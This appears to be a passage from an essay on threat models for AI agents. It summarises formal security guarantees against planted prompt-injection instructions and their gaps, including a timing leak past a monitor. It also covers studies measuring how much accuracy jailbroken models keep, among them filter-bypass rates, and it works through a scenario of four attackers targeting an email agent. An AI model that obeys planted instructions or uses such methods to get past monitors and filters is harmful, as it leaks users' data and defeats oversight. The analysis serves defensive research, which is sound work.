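No axis describes what the planted text looks like. The attacker may pick any text as the one the model obeys, so a defence has to work whether the text looks like an order or a recipe. Observation here means what the attacker can see, whereas perceptibility means what the victim or a bystander can see.

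Dongol calls an agent relatively secure if planted instructions reveal nothing that the task could not have revealed anyway. To define this, the paper imagines a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys an outsider. For any two possible values of a secret, s₁ and s₂, the requirement is:

if an attack on the real agent can tell s₁ from s₂, then some input to the reference agent can too

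Suppose an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who plants an instruction to get the calendar gains nothing new, because an ordinary meeting request would have worked. If the planted instruction also gets the attacker a password reset code, the assistant is insecure, because no meeting request would have produced the code.

The same defence can be secure against one attacker and insecure against another. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact wording of a reply, and the monitor lets the agent send that reply once. An outsider's email contains an instruction for the agent to send some private data first. The monitor blocks this unless the data matches the approved reply exactly. An attacker who sees only the messages receives the same reply whether or not the data matches. An attacker who can time each step learns whether it matches,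 because a match makes the reply arrive one step early.

Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that one defence prevents such leaks whatever text the model obeys. The defence is a monitor that withdraws every tool a planted instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads outside text, and never gives those tools back. The basic proof applies if the attacker sees only the content and order of messages, each planted instruction makes a single call, and the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. However, the defence makes the agent less useful, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it.

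The guarantee also has gaps. It covers only leaks, so it would not stop an agent from marking an email about a contract as read. It excludes agents that choose each action as they go. It can also permit a serious leak. If the reference agent tells anyone whether a single guess at a secret number is right, then for any two numbers some guess tells them apart, so an attack that reveals the whole number counts as relatively secure. Dongol defines a stricter version for such cases.

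### Payload

However attackers change an attack, it still has to serve their purpose. Spam has to carry its advert, and malware has to run. A filter can therefore check features that the attacker can't easily change. Gilmer and colleagues think even an imperfect malware detector can be useful for this reason.

For a jailbreak, the payload is a useful answer, which non-experts often can't recognise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, whose answers are known. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as:

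tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures the quality of the answers the attacker gets. The tax varied greatly between attacks that were about equally good at preventing refusals, so anyone counting only refusals would have rated a nearly useless attack as a success. Giving the model a long series of example answers reduced accuracy only slightly, while some attacks that rewrote the question reduced it by up to 92%.

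Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of mostly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protected with filters, that jailbreak got past the filters at least 92% of the time.

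The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. But their main tests used multiple-choice questions, and jailbreaks may harm performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test on a task for agents, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average.

The researchers also tested whether prompts with higher perplexity lead to more harmful answers. Longer jailbreaks did more harm, but once they controlled for length, perplexity did not help predict harm. Limiting fluency is therefore a poor substitute for limiting payload.

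The payload of planted instructions is usually an action, such as sending a file, but the action may be so small that requiring one hardly restricts the attacker. Hiding one email takes a single command, which can fit in any message, advert or document.

### Four attackers and one email agent

Suppose an employee at a small company uses an AI agent to order supplies. The agent reads and writes email, tracks parcels with a tool run by a delivery firm, and looks at product photographs on public websites. Four people might attack or misuse it.

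| Attacker | Goal | Access | Budget | Observers | Where perceptibility matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | Write fraudulent invoices | Types any prompt and sees every answer | Many tries, until someone closes the account | The AI provider, the employer, the people who get the invoices | In the invoices, not the prompt |
| A stranger who emails the agent | Have private files forwarded | Sends emails and sees only what comes back | Cheap copies to thousands of inboxes | Email filters, and the employee if she opens the message | In the email, if she reads it |
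| The delivery firm | Obtain the company's customer list | Sees each query and writes each reply | Repeated tries over a long contract | Monitoring software, and anyone who checks the records | In the records, if someone reads them |
| Someone who posts a product photograph | Have a poor product recommended | Supplies one picture and may see no answers | Computing time, and a copy of a similar model | Shoppers, the website's staff, the employee | In the photograph |

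Human perceptibility does not limit how strange the employee's prompt can be. A fluency filter would restrict her only if she used gibberish. Dongol's defence would not restrict her at all, because it treats the user's request as the trusted plan. The payload constrains her more, since an invoice with the wrong bank details or clumsy wording may not fool anyone. The provider and employer can also limit how many attempts she gets.

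The stranger has much less access but can reach many more victims. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. In Gray Swan's fixed collection, a single attempt on Fable 5.1 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a thousand inboxes would give the stranger one success on average. The email can be fluent, so a perplexity filter would not stop it. If the agent can no longer send files once it has read the email, the instruction fails no matter how it looks.

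The delivery firm is harder to guard against because the company chose to trust it. Alpay and Alpay allow for attackers who write what a tool returns but can't change the agent's basic instructions. Dongol excludes tools whose replies depend on the query, since the owner of such a tool could read the company's data in the query before deciding how to answer. A fluency filter might block honest replies, because they can be full of parcel codes. The firm is identifiable and under contract, so it has more to lose than the stranger if an auditor finds an undisguised instruction to the agent in the records. It would therefore prefer a reply that could pass for a software fault.

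Perceptibility limits the attacker mainly in the photograph, because the page exists to show it to people. Like the altered wallpapers and social media posts, the photograph only has to look ordinary, unless it replaces an official one that the manufacturer's staff could compare with the original.
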